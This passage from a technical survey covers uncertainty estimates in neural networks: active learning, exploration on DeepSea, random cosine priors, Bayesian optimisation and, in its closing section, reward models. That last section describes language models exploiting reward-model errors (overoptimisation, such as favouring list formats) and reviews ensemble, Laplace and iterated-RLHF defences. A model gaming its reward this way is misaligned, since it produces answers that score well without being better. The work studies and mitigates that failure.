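Active learning directly measures how much losing uncertainty harms a model's performance. Foong and colleagues tested this on the naval-engine data, which have 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. They started each model with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always picking the one for which the model's prediction was most uncertain. The table compares the resulting error with that of the same model given random examples. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

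| Model | Most uncertain examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (infinitely wide, one hidden layer) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by uncertainty cut the error to a third with exact inference, but made it six times as large with mean-field inference and one hidden layer. The mean-field model kept choosing examples far from the origin and took none from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it, so the result shows how bad the failure can be but not how common it is.

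### Exploration

An agent that learns from rewards faces the same problem over many steps. Osband and colleagues tested randomised prior functions on a task now known as DeepSea. The agent descends an N × N grid, moving left or right at each step. The only reward is in the far corner, and reaching it takes N correct moves in a row, each of which carries a small penalty. An agent moving at random would need about 2ᴺ attempts, or about a million for N = 20. An ensemble with randomised prior functions kept trying unvisited parts of the grid, and the number of attempts it needed grew roughly as N³.

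Vashishtha repeated the test for N = 20. An ensemble of 20 networks with random functions learned the task in about 5,200 attempts, while a standard agent never found the reward in 10,000 attempts in any of ten runs. His own method took about 600 attempts. It trains on invented experiences whose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, although almost every real reward in the task is zero or slightly negative. This optimism is useful, but it isn't an accurate belief about the task. Without the invented experiences, his method failed in all ten runs.

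DeepSea is also an unusually easy test for a random function. Each cell of the grid has its own input, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise, like the warning light. An unvisited cell therefore uses first-layer weights that training has never changed. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* that almost any random prior gives a useful novelty signal under this encoding. With continuous inputs, such as positions and speeds, the choice of random function matters more.

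### Random functions with a length scale

Osband and colleagues used random ReLU networks as their prior functions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that these networks are almost straight lines over the range of a typical problem. When the trainable part cancels a nearly straight function at two clusters, it also cancels it between them, as in the line prior's row of the first table in this section.

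Their alternative is a sum of m random cosine waves:

g(x) = √(2/m) Σᵢ cos(ωᵢx + bᵢ)

If the phases bᵢ are uniform and the frequencies ωᵢ come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ, then g has approximately the squared-exponential covariance with length scale ℓ. This gives an ensemble a Gaussian-process prior without any large matrix. On a one-dimensional problem with three clusters of data, an ordinary ensemble and an ensemble with random ReLU functions both lost their uncertainty between the clusters, while the cosine version kept it. The true curve came from a Gaussian process with length scale 1, so the test suited this type of prior.

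The advantage was less clear on eight real datasets with the middle third of each held out. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting held-out inputs where the model made large errors, and the correlation between predictive uncertainty and actual error.

| Model | AUROC | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 73.4% | 0.30 |
| Random ReLU functions | 74.9% | 0.18 |
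| Random cosines, length scale 0.25 | 84.4% | 0.18 |
| Random cosines, length scale 0.5 | 80.2% | 0.19 |

The cosine prior was best at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but the bootstrapped ensemble was better at ranking errors by size. Diaz-Bone and colleagues accept that their results don't establish better calibration of errors in general. A random function that doesn't depend on the labels can show that an input is far from the data, but not whether its label is hard to predict.

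Using this uncertainty in an agent creates another difficulty. Agents usually learn the value of a state partly from their own estimate for the next state, discounted by a factor γ. If the estimate includes a random function g, the trainable part has to fit the real reward plus γg(s′) − g(s), where s is the current state and s′ the next. The difference γg(s′) − g(s) acts like a meaningless random reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore use separate networks to learn the real value, cancel g on visited states, and pass the remaining uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones.

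Their full method, DEVOTE, visited more of the possible states than every competing method in a spiral maze and on a simulated running robot, and matched the best of them on DeepSea. It also earned the highest reward on two harder control tasks. Removing one component at a time showed that the cosine prior helped in both the maze and the running task, but the largest gain in the maze came from partly resetting the networks at intervals so that they could keep learning.

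In that comparison, Osband and colleagues' approach gave little benefit on DeepSea, which seems to contradict the original result. The agents may have had too few attempts. They had 500,000 steps, or 10,000 attempts, on a grid with N = 50. If the 5,200 attempts Vashishtha needed at N = 20 grow as N³, the approach would need about 80,000 at N = 50.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose DEVOTE's length scale for each task by testing four candidates and keeping the one that gave the best exploration, so it isn't a belief stated in advance. The chosen values ranged from 1 to 7.5. They can tune it this way because an agent can visit unfamiliar states and see what happens. They offer no theoretical guarantee, and they tested only agents that receive measurements of the state, not images. They warn that a simple smoothness assumption may not suit more complex inputs.

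### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of an expensive process, such as a chemical reaction. It fits a model to the trials so far and uses the model's mean and uncertainty to choose the next one. A common rule scores each input by its mean plus two standard deviations and picks the highest score. Suppose the two readings at x = −3 and x = 3 are both 1. Under the squared-exponential prior with length scale 1, the score is 1.19 at the readings and 2.02 halfway between them, so the next trial goes into the gap. If an approximation had the same means but limited the standard deviation in the gap to 0.1, as dropout would, the halfway point would score only 0.22. The search would then stay near the readings even if the best setting were at x = 0.

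In *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023), Yucen Lily Li, Tim Rudner and Andrew Gordon Wilson compared such models on a range of problems. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most successful approximation to the posterior of a fully Bayesian network, and deep ensembles did relatively poorly. Infinitely wide networks, for which inference is exact, looked particularly promising on problems with many input dimensions. But the ranking changed a lot from problem to problem, so a better approximation didn't make up for a poorly suited prior.

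Gaussian process approximations that reduce computation can also lose uncertainty when it is needed. A Bayesian linear model built from m random cosines has a degenerate prior, like the relevance vector machine, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues call the resulting false certainty variance starvation.

### Reward models

In active learning and exploration, too little uncertainty keeps a system away from unfamiliar inputs. In reward models, it draws the system towards them. A reward model gives a score r to each answer a language model might produce. Developers train it by maximum likelihood on pairs of answers that people have compared, with

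p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The comparisons constrain the scores only for answers like those that people saw.

Selecting for a high score favours answers whose scores are too high, and the largest errors tend to be on unfamiliar answers. Suppose all answers are equally good, 1% of them are unfamiliar, and errors in the score have a standard deviation of 0.1 on familiar answers and 1 on unfamiliar ones. The highest-scoring of 100 answers, one of them unfamiliar, is the unfamiliar one about 40% of the time. With 1,000 answers, ten of them unfamiliar, the highest-scoring answer is unfamiliar about 99% of the time, and its score tends to be higher even though the answer is no better.

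One defence against overoptimising a reward model is to train several and trust a score less where they disagree. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ensembles of five reward models, trained on the preferences of a larger one that stood in for human judgement. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from their average, almost eliminated overoptimisation when they used the result to pick the best of many answers.

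Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic later that year. They found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't end it, because all the members can make the same mistake. In one task, every member overrated answers formatted as lists. Ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately did better than ensembles whose members shared a pre-trained network and differed only in fine-tuning, but even the separately pre-trained members had errors in common.

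Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the error they share. If the score's error on unfamiliar answers has a shared part with standard deviation 0.8 and an individual part with standard deviation 0.6, the total standard deviation is 1. Averaging five members reduces it only to 0.84, and no number of members can bring it below 0.8. The members' disagreement reflects only the individual part, so a penalty based on it is too small where the shared error is large.

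In 2024, Adam Yang and colleagues instead applied a Laplace approximation to the small set of weights they had fine-tuned in a reward model. They found that penalising the model's uncertainty also reduced the problem when choosing the best of many answers. This method relies on unfamiliar answers having features that differ from those of familiar ones in directions the comparisons did not constrain. If a bad answer has features that people's comparisons seem to favour, such as a list format, the approximation can assign low uncertainty to a wrong score.

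The alternative is to collect comparisons of the language model's current answers, retrain the reward model, and repeat. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), again with a simulated judge. The language model tended to exploit the reward model less each round as the reward model's scores came closer to the judge's preferences, but the answers also improved less. Restarting the language model from its original weights each round worked most reliably. Language models that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from early exploitation.
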